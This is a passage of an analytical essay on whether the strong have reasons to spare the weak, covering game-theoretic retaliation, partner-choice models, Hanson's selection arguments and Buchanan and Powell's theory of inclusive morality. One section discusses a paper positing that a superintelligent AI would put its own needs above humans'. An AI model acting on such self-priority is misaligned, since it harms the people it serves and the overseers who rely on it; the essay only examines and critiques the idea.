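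The weak party can keep *P* low either by doing damage or by withholding something valuable. Diodotus appealed to both when he told the Athenians that a massacre at Mytilene would bring them longer sieges and less revenue. If the weak party can do neither, *P* stays close to *R*, and its threat to stop cooperating doesn't deter the strong party.

The strong party can also raise *P*, for instance by disarming its partner or finding other workers. A strong party with a discount factor of 0.8 will cooperate as long as *P* is at most 2.5. If it builds machines that raise *P* to 2.6, it will start to exploit a partner it has treated well for years, even though the partner has done nothing wrong and needs good treatment as much as before.

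Even when *P* is 3, the weak party may be able to gain some restraint by submitting. Suppose the weak party's payoffs are 5 for exploiting, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 after a breakdown and 0 for being exploited. The two could settle into a pattern in which the strong party alternates between exploiting the weak one and cooperating with it. The strong party would average 4 instead of 3, and the weak party 1.5 instead of 1. If both have discount factors of 0.9, neither gains by breaking the pattern. This arrangement is much like tribute. It gives the weak party very little, and it stops working once the strong party can get nearly as much by force alone.

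### Leaving for a better partner

A mistreated partner may also be able to leave. *Free to choose* contrasts "partner control", in which one party tries to change the other's behavior, with "partner choice", in which it looks for a better partner. Leaving doesn't require the ability to hurt the other party, so partner choice might protect people who would lose any fight.

Models of partner choice often start from the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, offers a division of some benefit. The other, the responder, can accept or refuse, and if they refuse, neither player gets anything. A selfish responder with no other possible partner will take any offer above zero, so a selfish proposer offers almost nothing. In 2011 Jean-Baptiste André and Nicolas Baumard published a model in which a responder who refuses can look for another partner. Chance decides who proposes in each new meeting,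 so each player can expect half the benefit on average next time. If finding a new partner is easy, nobody will accept much less than half.

This leaves out the kind of power that matters here, which is likely to give a strong individual the upper hand in every meeting. In *Evolution of equal division among unequal partners*, Debove, Baumard and André (2015) therefore simulated a population in which the stronger partner could always make the offer. Individuals were born strong or weak at random, but they inherited how much they would offer to strong and weak partners and the least they would accept from each. Those who collected more benefits over their lives left more offspring.

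At the start of the simulation, the strong offered the weak nothing. Their offers rose to nearly half over thousands of generations when individuals could find new partners quickly compared with how long partnerships lasted, but stayed very low when new partners were hard to find. The strong still gave about half when only 5% of the population was weak, and close to half in populations as small as 50.

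The weak do well here because they can partner with each other. When two weak individuals meet, each is equally likely to be the proposer, so each gets half on average. A strong individual who wants a weak partner therefore has to offer at least as much as the weak one could expect from waiting for another weak partner.

Let *x* be the share of the population that is weak, and let *k* be the fraction of its expected payoff that an individual keeps if it refuses an offer and waits for the next one. If a weak individual's average payoff is *w*, a strong partner needs to offer it only *kw*. So *w* = *x*/2 + (1 − *x*)*kw*, and the offer is *kx*/(2 − 2(1 − *x*)*k*).

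| Loss from refusing an offer | Offer if half the population is weak | Offer if one in twenty is weak |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49% | 42% |
| 10% | 41% | 16% |
| 50% | 17% | 2% |

If there is only one weak individual, *x* is effectively zero and so is the offer, however easy it is to leave. Every other partner it could choose is also strong and has no reason to offer more. Partner choice therefore can't protect a being that is weaker than everyone it might deal with.

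Debove and colleagues accept that fairness also could not evolve in their model if strong individuals could force others to deal with them. They add that guards have less time to produce anything because they have to watch whom their partners meet. This resembles Gauthier's point about the resources spent on guards and whips, and it has the same weakness, since a society that finds a way to watch people with little effort can trap them without giving up much production. They suggest that the difficulty of changing partners might help explain why societies range from mild inequality to slavery, but they call this speculative.

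Another limit of the 2015 model is that strength affects who makes the offer but not how much a pair can produce, so a weak partner is as useful as a strong one. Debove, Baumard and André (2017) dropped this assumption in *On the evolutionary origins of equity*, simulating individuals who produced either 1 or 2 units of a resource. When partners were easy to find, the more productive member of a mixed pair received about 66% of what the two produced. Two highly productive individuals can make 4 units together and keep 2 each, so one of them will join a less productive partner only for at least 2 of the 3 units that pair makes, which leaves the partner at most 1.

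Each individual therefore receives what it contributes. If we extend this reasoning, someone who could add only 0.1 units to a partner's 2 would receive about 5% of the total. Partner choice can remove the advantage of being able to impose terms, but someone who could add nothing would still receive nothing, as in Gauthier's theory.

Freedom to choose partners may make the weak worse off. *Partner choice in social dilemmas can increase resource inequality* describes an experiment with 336 people in groups of eight, whose members differed in resources and productivity. The experiment tested whether the better-off would team up with one another and leave out the rest. The researchers point out that someone with few resources may want to cooperate and still be unable to attract a partner.

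Outside options also depend on the environment. *Nothing better to do?* uses simulations to study why biologists seldom see partner choice in other animals, and concludes that partner choice depends on the availability of both partners and resources. An animal gains little by leaving a bad partner if it has nothing worth doing elsewhere. For the same reason, a famine could weaken the position of people who had been free to walk away.

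People's sense of fairness doesn't fit these models perfectly. DeScioli (2013) objects that if fairness came from partner choice, people would accept whatever division supply and demand produced, yet they often think prices in competitive markets are unfair. A worker who accepts a very low wage because there are no other jobs has got the best deal available, but many people would still say the employer is exploiting him.

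Debove and colleagues (2017) think that people evolved a genuine preference for fairness because their ancestors' partners could go elsewhere, and that people now apply it without calculating what a partner's alternatives are. If so, someone might deal fairly even with a partner who can't leave. But the models don't show that this preference would last if most people were dealing with partners who couldn't leave.

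### The chance of meeting someone stronger

Even an agent with nothing to fear from the weak might one day be at the mercy of someone stronger. The Melians' warning to Athens was an early version of the argument that the strong should be kind for this reason.

Suppose an agent loses *c* by sparing the weak and would gain *b* if a stronger agent spared it. Let *q* be the chance that it meets a stronger agent, and let *r* be how much sparing the weak raises the chance that the stronger agent will spare it. The agent gains on average by sparing the weak if *qrb* is greater than *c*. If *c* is 1, *b* is 100 and *q* is 0.1, then *r* has to be greater than 0.1, so sparing the weak would have to raise the chance that the stronger agent spares it by more than ten percentage points.

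If *r* is zero, the danger of being at a stronger agent's mercy gives no reason for kindness, and an agent would do better to use the resources that sparing the weak would take on its own defences. People who argue that this danger is a reason for kindness usually dwell on *q* and *b*, because a stronger agent is easy to imagine and being at its mercy is a terrible thought.

The argument also weakens as an agent becomes more dominant. If the chance of meeting a stronger agent falls from 0.1 to 0.001, *r* would have to be greater than 10, which is impossible because a probability can't rise by more than 1. *r* would also have to be greater than 1 if *q* stayed at 0.1 but the agent lost more than 10 by sparing the weak. So the argument can justify small sacrifices by an agent that is unsure whether it has a superior, but not large ones by an agent that is nearly certain it has none.

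If survival is worth almost anything to the agent, *b* may be far greater than 100. With *b* at 1,000,000 and *q* at 0.001, *r* needs to be only slightly more than 0.001. But an effect this small is very hard to estimate, and kindness could also lower the agent's chance of survival by a similarly small amount. A stronger agent might take mercy as a sign of weakness, as the Athenians feared their subjects would, or might prefer to ally with the ruthless. If these possibilities make *r* even slightly negative, a larger *b* strengthens the case against kindness.

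A convention could make *r* positive. Suppose every agent spares those who have spared others and exploits those who have not. An agent that expects others to follow this rule has a good reason to follow it too. If *r* is 1, giving up 1 unit to spare the weak brings an expected benefit of 10. The rule is also easy to enforce, because a strong agent that punishes a merciless one keeps the unit it would have given up by sparing it.

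This convention holds only if stronger agents can find out how a weaker one behaved when it had the upper hand, and a good record is hard to fake. The agents also have to be unsure whether they are at the top. An agent that knows it has no superior gains nothing by following the rule, and if the agent just below knows this, it has no selfish reason to follow the rule either. The agents must also expect one another to follow the rule. If everyone expects everyone else to exploit the weak whatever their record, *r* is zero and exploitation is the best reply. Mercy and exploitation can each sustain themselves with the same payoffs, so a merciful order could last but won't necessarily arise.

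*r* could also be positive if agents reason alike. An agent that decides to spare the weak may learn from its own decision that a stronger agent, working through the same problem, is likely to do the same. Evidential decision theorists count this as a reason to spare the weak, because they recommend the act that gives the best evidence of a good outcome. Causal decision theorists don't, because sparing the weak doesn't cause the stronger agent to do the same. Even on the evidential view, the two decisions have to be linked closely enough to push *r* above 0.1 in the first example. A much stronger agent might have different aims and a different way of thinking, which would weaken the link.

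Athens is one historical case, though it's hard to conclude much from it. Sparta spared the city despite the Athenian massacre at Melos, and none of the reasons ancient writers give concerns how Athens had treated the weak.

*Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (Van Belle, 2026) applies a version of the argument to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. Under its "recurprocity" principle, a blend of "recursive" and "reciprocity", an AI that treats humans well may expect or hope that its own more advanced successor will treat it well in turn. A footnote extends this to later generations. Van Belle rates his confidence in the principle as "high", but he calls his ratings subjective and tentative and says that no empirical evidence supports his list of principles. He also gives high confidence to a "gradualist"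 principle, on which a superintelligence would put its own needs above those of humans.

An AI has a selfish reason to be kind to humans only if it expects its successor's mercy to depend on how it treats them. Recurprocity therefore needs a successor that checks its predecessor's record and decides whether to spare it based on that record. Van Belle describes recurprocity as a special case of the Golden Rule, the principle of treating others as one would like to be treated. But a successor that followed the Golden Rule would spare its predecessor however the predecessor had treated humans. *r* would then be zero, and the predecessor would gain nothing by being kind to humans.

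An AI that builds its own successor may also be able to protect itself more directly, by building one that will treat it well. Kindness to humans would help if the successor learned its values by watching how its predecessor behaved. That is possible, but the principle doesn't establish that successors learn this way.

### What competition removes

The models of retaliation and of meeting someone stronger are about what a selfish agent would choose. According to the selection hypothesis, moral concern can disappear even if everyone who has it wants to keep it, just because they grow a little more slowly than those who don't have it.

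In *This is the Dream Time* (2009), collected in *Our Motives*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that people today are rich enough to act on beliefs and values that don't help them survive or reproduce. He thinks humans evolved to spend more on charity and morals in good times, when they have enough to invest in allies and reputation, and that the whole modern era is very good by ancestral standards. In a 2021 essay in the same collection, he adds that people judge their social status partly by their absolute wealth, so as societies grow richer, more people feel and behave like leaders, who make peace within their groups and have wider moral circles. His explanation for the spread of moral concern is similar to the security hypothesis, but it is a conjecture, and the trends he cites for it, such as falling violence, could have other causes.

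Hanson doesn't expect today's prosperity to last. If income doubled every century for a million years, it would grow by a factor of about 10^3000, while the galaxy has only about 10^70 atoms, so income growth must eventually slow. Some groups have many more children than others, and he expects their descendants to multiply until most people live near subsistence, unless a strong central authority prevents it. People would then have little left to spend on anything that doesn't help them survive or reproduce.

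In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson imagines an extreme case in which our descendants spread through space for hundreds of thousands of years, settling resource-rich places and sending out "seeds" to settle the next ones. Their technology has stopped improving, and nobody can control the whole frontier. Colonists who spend resources on anything except growing and moving on fall behind, and latecomers find the best places taken. After many generations, nearly everyone at the front descends from colonists who spent very little on luxuries. Hanson doesn't discuss moral concern, but sparing a weak population that lived on useful resources would slow a colony down like any other luxury.

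He thinks there is at least a 5% chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5% of our descendants in a million years. He offers the scenario partly as a baseline for comparing other scenarios.

Selection can act on small differences in growth. Suppose two lineages start at equal size. One grows by 2% a year, and the other uses a small share of its resources to spare the weak and grows by 1.9%. After *t* years, the ratio of the slower lineage's size to the faster one's is (1.019/1.02)^*t*.

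| Years | Share of the slower lineage |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 27% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% |

After 1,000 years the slower lineage is still about 150 million times its original size, so it has lost influence even though it has grown. It would shrink if the two lineages had to share a fixed amount of land or energy. If each began with a million members, the total stayed at two million, and their relative growth was unchanged, the slower lineage would have about 15,000 members after 5,000 years and about 110 after 10,000.

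These are long periods, and a difference of 0.1 percentage points would hardly be noticeable within a century. With a larger difference, the slower lineage's share would fall faster. If that lineage grew by only 1% a year, its share would fall below 1% in about 500 years. Organisms or machines that reproduce every few days could go through the same process very quickly. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, has applied similar reasoning to competition among AI systems.

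### When selection fails

The arithmetic assumes that concern for the weak slows a lineage's growth every year. Suppose instead that the lineage gives up a tenth of its resources once, to create a permanent refuge for the weak, and then grows as fast as its rival. Its share falls to about 47% and stays there. Whether selection removes concern therefore depends partly on how a society provides for the weak. A refuge that needs no further spending is much safer from competition than a subsidy that taxpayers must renew every year, although a rival might still seize the refuge.

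In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi discusses a suggestion by Carl Shulman and Paul Christiano that groups whose values put them at a competitive disadvantage might compete as hard as anyone else until they are safe, and only then act on those values. Such a group would lose nothing to its rivals while it waited, but it would do nothing for the weak, who might not survive the competition. The group's values would also have to last through a long period in which its members never acted on them.

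The arithmetic also assumes that children inherit their parents' concern for the weak, or lack of it, and that nobody changes sides. Suppose instead that each year one in 2,000 members of the faster lineage comes to care about the weak, joins the slower lineage and grows at its rate, while nobody moves the other way. The slower lineage then stays at about half the population indefinitely. A little successful persuasion can cancel a small disadvantage in growth. Members of the slower lineage may also envy their richer neighbours and copy them, which would have the opposite effect.

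Hanson accepts that his analysis works only if colonists' "personalities", meaning their goals and habits, are stable and varied enough, and if there are enough generations. If personalities changed often, selection would have little effect. This seriously limits the argument when applied to humans, whose moral views often differ from their parents'. It may be less serious for agents that can copy themselves exactly.

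The remaining assumption is that nothing restrains the competition. Assadi uses "evolutionary future" to mean one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His main historical example is the rise of agriculture. Farming fed more people from the same land than hunting and gathering did, so farming societies tended to win when they fought foragers over territory. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than foragers, but over thousands of years foragers had to move away, die or take up farming.

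Selection may be weak today, since many disadvantageous practices survive, but Assadi gives two reasons why this could be temporary. First, people live well above subsistence, which gives them room to follow their values, but that may end when growth does. Second, technology changes too fast for selection to favour the institutions that suit any one stage of it. If technology eventually stops changing, there would be enough time for this to happen.

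Assadi considers three things that could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but that people don't want. Independent states or groups could agree to restrain themselves, as many countries did when they limited the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Defence could also become so much easier than attack that a group could ignore its competitors. Some hunter-gatherers on remote islands were in this position until farmers had ships that could reach them.

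If competition is bound to produce an evolutionary future when all three are absent, the probability of such a future is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of these).

Assadi gives no estimates of his own. Someone who put the chance of a world government at 30%, the chance of coordination without one at 30%, and the chance of a defensive advantage without either at 40% would get 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 29%, for the chance that none of the three happens. This isn't the probability that moral concern will disappear, because competition might preserve some forms of it, for example if being kind to the helpless made a group's other partners trust it more.

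The three conditions also protect whatever values people hold when the conditions take effect, even bad ones. Assadi warns that a world government could turn into a lasting tyranny. Bad values could also last in the regions that Hanson's frontier leaves behind. Conquering a settled colony there takes more resources than the conqueror would gain, so the people who stay can live as they like for a very long time. With no competitor to endanger them or make them change, their descendants could keep up the founders' practices, whether those were caring for weaker beings or keeping slaves.

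## How concern for those who cannot repay could have evolved

It is surprising that anyone cares about the helpless if natural selection removes traits that leave their holders with fewer offspring. Biologists have good explanations for concern within families. In 1964 W. D. Hamilton showed that a gene for helping relatives can spread when *rb* > *c*, where *c* is the number of offspring the helper loses, *b* is the number the recipient gains, and *r* is their relatedness, which is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. A gene for giving up one offspring can therefore spread if the sacrifice gives a full sibling more than two extra offspring, or a first cousin more than eight. For an unrelated stranger *r* is close to zero, so no realistic benefit is large enough.

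Reciprocity leads people to help unrelated partners, but only those who can return the help or withhold something. Competition between groups may explain why people make sacrifices for members of their own group who never return the favour, since groups with more cooperative members tend to win. But the same competition penalises generosity to rival groups. None of this explains concern for a foreigner one will never meet, a person too disabled to reciprocate, or a pig.

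### The inclusivist anomaly

Buchanan and Powell call this gap the "inclusivist anomaly" and find it in four features of present-day morality. Many people think that cruelty wrongs the animal itself, and that a moral rule can't treat people differently just because of their race or sex. They also think that every human being is entitled to certain treatment from their government, and that it is unjust to deny resources to people who can neither contribute to society nor threaten it. Governments also act on these beliefs, spending a lot of money to enforce animal welfare laws and support disabled people even when budgets are tight.

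Buchanan and Powell consider several evolutionary explanations and reject them. One is that generosity to the helpless is a display that, like a peacock's tail, attracts mates by proving that the individual has resources to spare. For this to be true, generous people would have to gain more in mating than they lose elsewhere, and that advantage would have to be the reason inclusivist norms spread. Buchanan and Powell think both claims are too implausible to take seriously.

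Another possibility is that wide concern is a side effect of some useful trait. Female spotted hyenas, for example, have a very large clitoris because selection for aggression raised their testosterone, which also enlarges the clitoris. That side effect appeared along with the trait, but humans could sympathise, follow norms and take another's perspective for tens of thousands of years before large numbers of them objected to slavery or factory farming. Buchanan and Powell conclude that something other than these capacities must have made the difference. They accept that a side effect may not appear until the environment changes, and say that nobody has identified a suitable change. But in their own theory, wide concern depends on safety and wealth, and an increase in these comes close to being such a change.

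A third suggestion is that pictures of distant suffering might mistakenly trigger a sympathetic response that evolved for neighbours. Similarly, unrelated children who grow up together on Israeli kibbutzim rarely marry, apparently because being raised together triggers a mechanism for avoiding incest between siblings. Buchanan and Powell reply that closeness doesn't reliably produce sympathy even between neighbours. In the Rwandan genocide, most of the killers were within arm's reach of their victims, and many had lived beside them.

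### Armour that grows only in danger

Buchanan and Powell argue against those they call "evoconservatives", who think evolution has left humans with a fixed tendency to favour their own group, so attempts to widen the moral circle will soon reach a limit. They answer by comparing humans to water fleas. Some species of water flea grow spines and helmets only if they detect chemical traces of predators in the water where they develop. Armour slows a flea down and takes energy to grow, so a flea in safe water is better off without it. Biologists call a trait like this adaptively plastic, meaning the same genes produce different results in different environments.

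In Buchanan and Powell's theory, exclusivist morality, which confines concern to one's own group, is a defence that people develop when they grow up amid signs that outsiders are dangerous. These signs include violence, infectious disease, competition for scarce resources, and newcomers who take without contributing or don't share the group's norms. But hostility to outsiders also rules out trade, marriage and military alliances with them. Early human groups that could relax their hostility when their neighbours were harmless would therefore have done better than groups that were always hostile. Buchanan and Powell compare this mechanism to a toggle, but add that a dial may be a better comparison, since moralities can be inclusive to different degrees, and in some respects but not others.

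Humans also differ from fleas in learning about danger from one another. This lets them discover a threat without being attacked, but it also lets false alarms spread. Buchanan and Powell think selection made people prone to such alarms because trusting an enemy could be fatal, whereas a false alarm only meant missing an opportunity.

Suppose trusting a harmless stranger brings a gain of 1 and trusting a dangerous one brings a loss of 100. Trusting strangers is then beneficial on average only if fewer than 1 in 101 are dangerous. A group would be better off treating all strangers as enemies even if 98 out of 100 meant no harm. If police, courts and medicine reduce the loss to 4, trust is beneficial on average whenever fewer than 1 in 5 strangers are dangerous. So people could become far more welcoming without any change in their genes or values.

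But trust is different from moral concern. In this example, people act out of self-interest in both environments. A helpless being with nothing to trade offers no gain and poses no danger, so self-interest gives them no reason to treat it well or badly. Buchanan and Powell recognize the difference, writing that through most of history even friendly relations between groups probably rested on self-interest.

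They therefore need a second element, which they call "open-ended normativity": people's ability to examine moral rules, revise them and act on the revised version, even when doing so reduces their own reproduction. For example, someone who thinks it is wrong to hurt dogs can learn that pigs suffer in much the same way, notice the inconsistency and stop eating pork. Charles Darwin similarly thought that once people sympathised with their whole nation, "only an artificial barrier" stopped them from sympathising with every nation and race.

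Buchanan and Powell don't explain how the ability to reflect on morality evolved, and they doubt that a standard evolutionary explanation would work. The comparison with water fleas therefore explains less than it first seems to. It explains why hostility fades in safe conditions, which gives people more room to reflect on their morality, but concern for beings who cannot repay it comes from that reflection.

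### Inclusivist morality as a luxury good

Buchanan and Powell draw three hypotheses from the theory. According to H1, inclusivist morality is a luxury good, likely to be widespread and stable only where people have overcome the harsh conditions in which human morality evolved. According to H2, it can erode if those conditions return or seem to. H1 and H2 make up their version of the security hypothesis. According to H3, ordinary biases, together with bad ways of spreading information, can make people wrongly believe that the conditions have returned, especially if powerful people benefit from the belief.

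In support of H1, Buchanan and Powell point out that mass movements against slavery and cruelty to animals appeared at roughly the same time as the great rise in productivity that began in Britain and western Europe in the mid-eighteenth century. For H2, they cite evidence that racism and xenophobia increase in severe economic downturns, that people in war zones and failed states cling more tightly to their own group, and that epidemics lead to harsh treatment of immigrants. These are correlations, and the first covers a period when much else in European life also changed.

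Religious vegetarianism in Asia is a difficult case for H1, because Jains, Hindus and Buddhists spared animals long before anyone was rich by modern standards. Buchanan and Powell reply that these believers may have been trying to escape the cycle of rebirth rather than acting for the animals' sake. That is probably true of some of them, but an early Jain scripture, the *Acaranga Sutra*, says that all beings love life and hate pain, which sounds like concern for the animals themselves. Buchanan and Powell make a stronger point when they say that reforms backed by law across whole societies came much later.

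On their view, therefore, inclusivist morality can spread widely only if people escape the harsh conditions. Escaping them requires producing enough that sharing with outsiders isn't dangerous, as well as markets, security arrangements or other institutions that let groups cooperate peacefully. A society also needs good ways of spreading and testing beliefs. When Britain's campaign against slavery succeeded, the country was richer and safer than ever, but it also had cheap printing, high literacy, freedom of expression and a government that responded to public opinion.

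Buchanan and Powell deny that these conditions are sufficient. They say that safety makes inclusivist morality possible but doesn't ensure that it will develop. Old norms can outlast the circumstances that produced them. Herders from lawless regions, where a reputation for violence deterred thieves, settled much of the American South, and their code of honour survived long after policing was established. People in safe societies also continue to favour their own group, even when they no longer hate others. And people can use a printing press to spread contempt as easily as sympathy. In a later chapter, Buchanan and Powell say that the recent trend toward inclusion "is not inevitable or perhaps even probable".

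Buchanan and Powell's main evidence for H3 is that political movements have created a false sense of danger. They describe a teachers' manual from Nazi Germany with instructions to teach the Golden Rule but make clear that it applied only to "racial comrades". In the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, eugenicists turned the same fears against members of their own societies. They described people with supposedly bad genes as carriers of an infection that passed from parent to child, and calculated how much wealth these "useless eaters" would consume. Many of the people they wanted to sterilise could hardly have threatened anyone, so being harmless doesn't protect the weak if others can be persuaded that feeding them is dangerous.

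H3 also makes the theory harder to test. H2 explains why a poor society becomes cruel, and if a rich and safe society becomes cruel, a defender of the theory can say that its people wrongly thought they were in danger. Buchanan and Powell reply that philosophers of science no longer treat falsifiability as the gold standard, and that the question is whether the theory helps to explain most of what we want to explain. That may be a fair test of a broad framework, but it is a weak test of a prediction about how secure people will behave. Researchers could test the prediction more strictly by measuring how threatened people feel before a society turns on a minority, rather than inferring their fear from the cruelty afterwards.

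### Critics of the theory

Sauer (2019), in *Butchering Benevolence Moral Progress beyond the Expanding Circle*, argues that Buchanan and Powell concede too much to the evoconservatives. Societies suffering from poverty and ethnic violence need inclusion most. If inclusivist attitudes can grow only amid peace and prosperity, those societies cannot develop them, and the attitudes will flourish only where people already cooperate in the ways the attitudes were supposed to bring about.

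Buchanan and Powell can reply that, in their theory, harsh conditions and exclusivist attitudes cause each other, so a society can escape both by changing the conditions first. Vaccines, better harvests and a working police force don't require anyone to love outsiders. This reply is reasonable, but it means the weak have to wait while others make their society safe, and some will die before that happens.

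One of Sauer's two other remedies is to redirect disgust. He thinks evolution limits sympathy much more than it limits disgust, which is powerful and can attach to almost anything, in rich and poor societies. People can lose their revulsion at interracial marriage, or come to feel revulsion at those who oppose it. But eugenicists also used disgust, comparing their targets to vermin and sewage, so its flexibility helps whoever is better at propaganda. In one of Sauer's examples, people who object to meat on moral grounds come to find it disgusting. Their disgust reinforces a concern for animals that they already had.

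His other remedy is to build institutions that make people's motives irrelevant. A market gets strangers to serve one another without benevolence, and elections make ambitious politicians pay some attention to what the majority wants. These institutions do a lot for people who can buy, sell or vote, but much less for a calf or a person with a profound intellectual disability, who cannot. Sauer convincingly explains how cooperation can spread among people who are useful to one another, but he leaves out most of what made the inclusivist anomaly puzzling.

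In *Moral hard-wiring and moral enhancement*, Persson and Savulescu answer an earlier version of the theory. They favour research into drugs and other biomedical methods that might strengthen moral motivation, and they think Buchanan and Powell underestimate how much of human partiality is fixed. People care most about close relatives, less about friends and associates, and hardly at all about strangers, even when no enemy threatens them. Nepotism flourishes in courts and palaces even though nobody there is hungry. Persson and Savulescu argue that this is because the best things in life, such as power, high status and the most attractive mates, are always scarce. Safe and wealthy people therefore still compete, and some trigger for exclusion is always present.

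This is a serious problem for the comparison with water fleas, which respond to a single chemical signal that is often absent. Persson and Savulescu give other examples that have nothing to do with threat. People care less about harms in the distant future, and more about one visible victim than about many known only from statistics. In their 2018 book, Buchanan and Powell accept part of the criticism, writing that favouritism toward one's own group varies less with circumstances than hostility to others does. They could add that a mother who puts her own child first can still believe that other children have rights. Even then, safety has a smaller role, because it may reduce hatred while doing little about indifference.

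Persson and Savulescu also doubt that people are very committed to inclusivist morality. European Union law requires member states to give "full regard" to the welfare of animals as sentient beings, while farmers in those states breed and kill billions of animals for food. Few rich countries have reached the United Nations target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid. Buchanan and Powell reply that people also break the rule against lying, and nobody concludes that honesty is just an aspiration. This comparison is only partly convincing, because most people tell the truth most of the time, even when a lie would benefit them, whereas the treatment of farm animals departs from the official principle every day and on a huge scale. Many people probably have some concern for the powerless but give it up fairly easily when it requires much sacrifice.

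The philosopher Kim Sterelny agrees with Buchanan and Powell that moral thinking is flexible, although he explains its evolution differently. He objects that, in claiming greater inclusion is progress, they reject without argument the view, held by some philosophers, that obligations arise from relationships, such as those among people who live and work together. On that view, a society that denies rights to outsiders may be making no mistake.

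Their book gives a partial answer. They say that giving up the most extreme forms of exclusion is uncontroversially progress, and they accept that more inclusion isn't always better, since special ties also matter. This avoids an absurd position, but it doesn't show why someone who recognises only obligations to fellow cooperators is wrong. *Reply to Comments* (2019) acknowledges that other commentators raised similar doubts, including whether anyone can theorise about moral progress without first assuming a moral theory. Their account of when moral circles widen could still be correct even if they have no good answer to this.

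Tiribelli (2021), in *Debating Buchanan's Our Moral Fate*, discusses a later book that Buchanan wrote alone, in which he applies the phrase "luxury good" to moral reasoning itself. He thinks people can reason critically about morality, widely and without much constraint, only once they have far more resources than they need to survive and reproduce. Tiribelli argues that morally meaningful reasoning can't be a luxury good. She asks for a moral justification of the conditions Buchanan calls necessary, and for an explanation of what gives the principles that guide the reasoning their authority.

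Buchanan's claim is about how many people reason in this way and when, so it allows for a poor villager who thinks hard about what he owes to strangers. Tiribelli asks what makes such reasoning worth following. The two positions are compatible, just as few people may have time to study mathematics even though a proof's validity doesn't depend on anyone's income. Her questions would be more damaging if Buchanan judged whether a moral conclusion was correct by the wealth of the people who reached it.

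### Coalitions of the weak

A rival account starts from conflict inside groups. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm noticed that nomadic hunter-gatherers usually have no boss, although chimpanzees, gorillas and people in most larger societies do. In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), he argued that foragers want to dominate others but dislike being dominated even more, so the rank and file combine against anyone who tries it. They begin with criticism and ridicule. If that fails, they may ignore the man's orders, leave him behind, drive him out or kill him. The !Kung of the Kalahari, for example, make fun of the meat a successful hunter brings home so that he won't come to think of himself as a chief.

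Boehm called this arrangement a "reverse dominance hierarchy", because the weaker members jointly dominate the strongest. It resembles the confederacy that Hobbes thought could kill the strongest man. In *Moral Origins* (2012), Boehm added that generations of such punishment favoured people who had absorbed the group's rules and so kept out of trouble. On this account, conscience began as a way to avoid a coalition's anger.

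The primatologist Richard Wrangham gives the killings a larger role. In *The Goodness Paradox* (2019), he distinguishes reactive aggression, an angry response to provocation, from proactive aggression, which people plan. Compared with chimpanzees, humans rarely lash out at one another, but they are very good at organised killing. According to Wrangham's execution hypothesis, language allowed men to plot together and kill a violent bully at little risk. Over hundreds of thousands of years, these killings would have removed many of the most reactively aggressive men from the population, much as farmers breed aggression out of livestock.

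There may be more than one route to tameness. Hare, Wobber and Wrangham argued in 2012 that bonobos also domesticated themselves. Bonobos have smaller skulls and teeth and shorter faces than chimpanzees, changes that also appear in domesticated animals. Buchanan and Powell, who use this work, favour the explanation that bonobos live where food is plentiful and stays in one place, so their groups have less to fight over. This explanation is closer to the security hypothesis than Wrangham's account of humans is, in which weaker men became safe from stronger men because the weaker could kill the stronger.

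Boehm's and Wrangham's accounts don't require the coalition to care about the weakest member of the group, since its members may each be protecting themselves. Sergey Gavrilets, a theoretical biologist, tried to show how an urge to help victims could evolve. His 2012 paper, *On the Evolutionary Origins of the Egalitarian Syndrome*, models a group in which individuals compete for resources and reproductive success, and stronger ones take resources from weaker ones. He found that under fairly general conditions, everyone else in the group gains if someone stops the theft.

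A simple illustration shows why. Suppose that three individuals have 2 units of food each, and that reproductive success is proportional to the square of what each one has. All three have an equal share of the group's reproduction, or 33%. If a bully takes 1 unit from a victim, the squares become 9 for the bully, 1 for the victim and 4 for the bystander, whose share falls to 4/14, or about 29%. The bystander has lost no food, but it now faces a stronger competitor. In a group of 30, the same theft would lower a bystander's share only from 3.33% to 3.28%. (If success simply rose in proportion to food, the bystander would lose nothing in either group.)

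The bystander in the group of three therefore gains nearly 5 percentage points if the theft fails. If siding with the victim makes failure 60 percentage points more likely, the bystander gains almost 3 points on average by intervening, and benefits overall if the expected loss from the fight is smaller than that. In Gavrilets's simulations, this kind of advantage led to a genetic tendency to take the victim's side, and inequality within groups fell dramatically. He suggested that compassion and a dislike of inequality could have developed from this tendency.

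In this model, the helper benefits even if the victim never does anything in return, so an individual too weak to repay a favour could still have attracted help. But the victim and the bully must both belong to the helper's group, because the helper gains by holding back a competitor. The model gives no similar reason to defend a foreigner, or to defend a deer against a hunter who shares the meat with the helper.

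Buchanan and Powell make a broader version of this criticism. Hunter-gatherers who tolerate no bosses within their own group have often been very brutal to neighbouring groups. Their egalitarian norms also apply mainly among men, and rarely within the family. Buchanan and Powell think we should expect these limits if the norms evolved to support cooperation in hunting and war. The coalition account may therefore explain how people developed a conscience and a dislike of bullying, but not why some of them later applied these to everyone.

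### If no coalition can check the agent

Suppose one member of the group becomes so strong that the others can't stop it even by acting together. In the illustration, joining the victim might now raise the chance of preventing a theft by only 1 percentage point, which makes intervening worth less than a twentieth of a point. Bystanders would do better to stay out of the way, and the strong individual could take what it wanted without fear.

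Boehm's account predicts that such an individual will usually dominate the others, because the desire to do so never went away. This fits the history of hierarchy, in which chiefs and kings gained power once they controlled stores of food and armed followers. But if Boehm is right about conscience, a person who grew up under the coalition's rules might go on obeying them after escaping its control. The power of the weak would then explain how the restraint began, but would not be needed to maintain it. It is less clear how long the restraint would last in the person's descendants, since selection would no longer act against those who lacked it.

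Wrangham's account is less hopeful. The killings he describes reduced hot-tempered violence, and a ruler would inherit that calmer temperament. But they didn't reduce planned violence, and may have favoured people who were good at it. Wrangham had earlier argued that a party of chimpanzees attacks members of a neighbouring group when it outnumbers them enough to kill at little risk. If humans share this tendency, an agent that no one could check would seldom fly into a rage at the weak, but it might kill them when it saw some advantage. This prediction is close to the rough-equality hypothesis.

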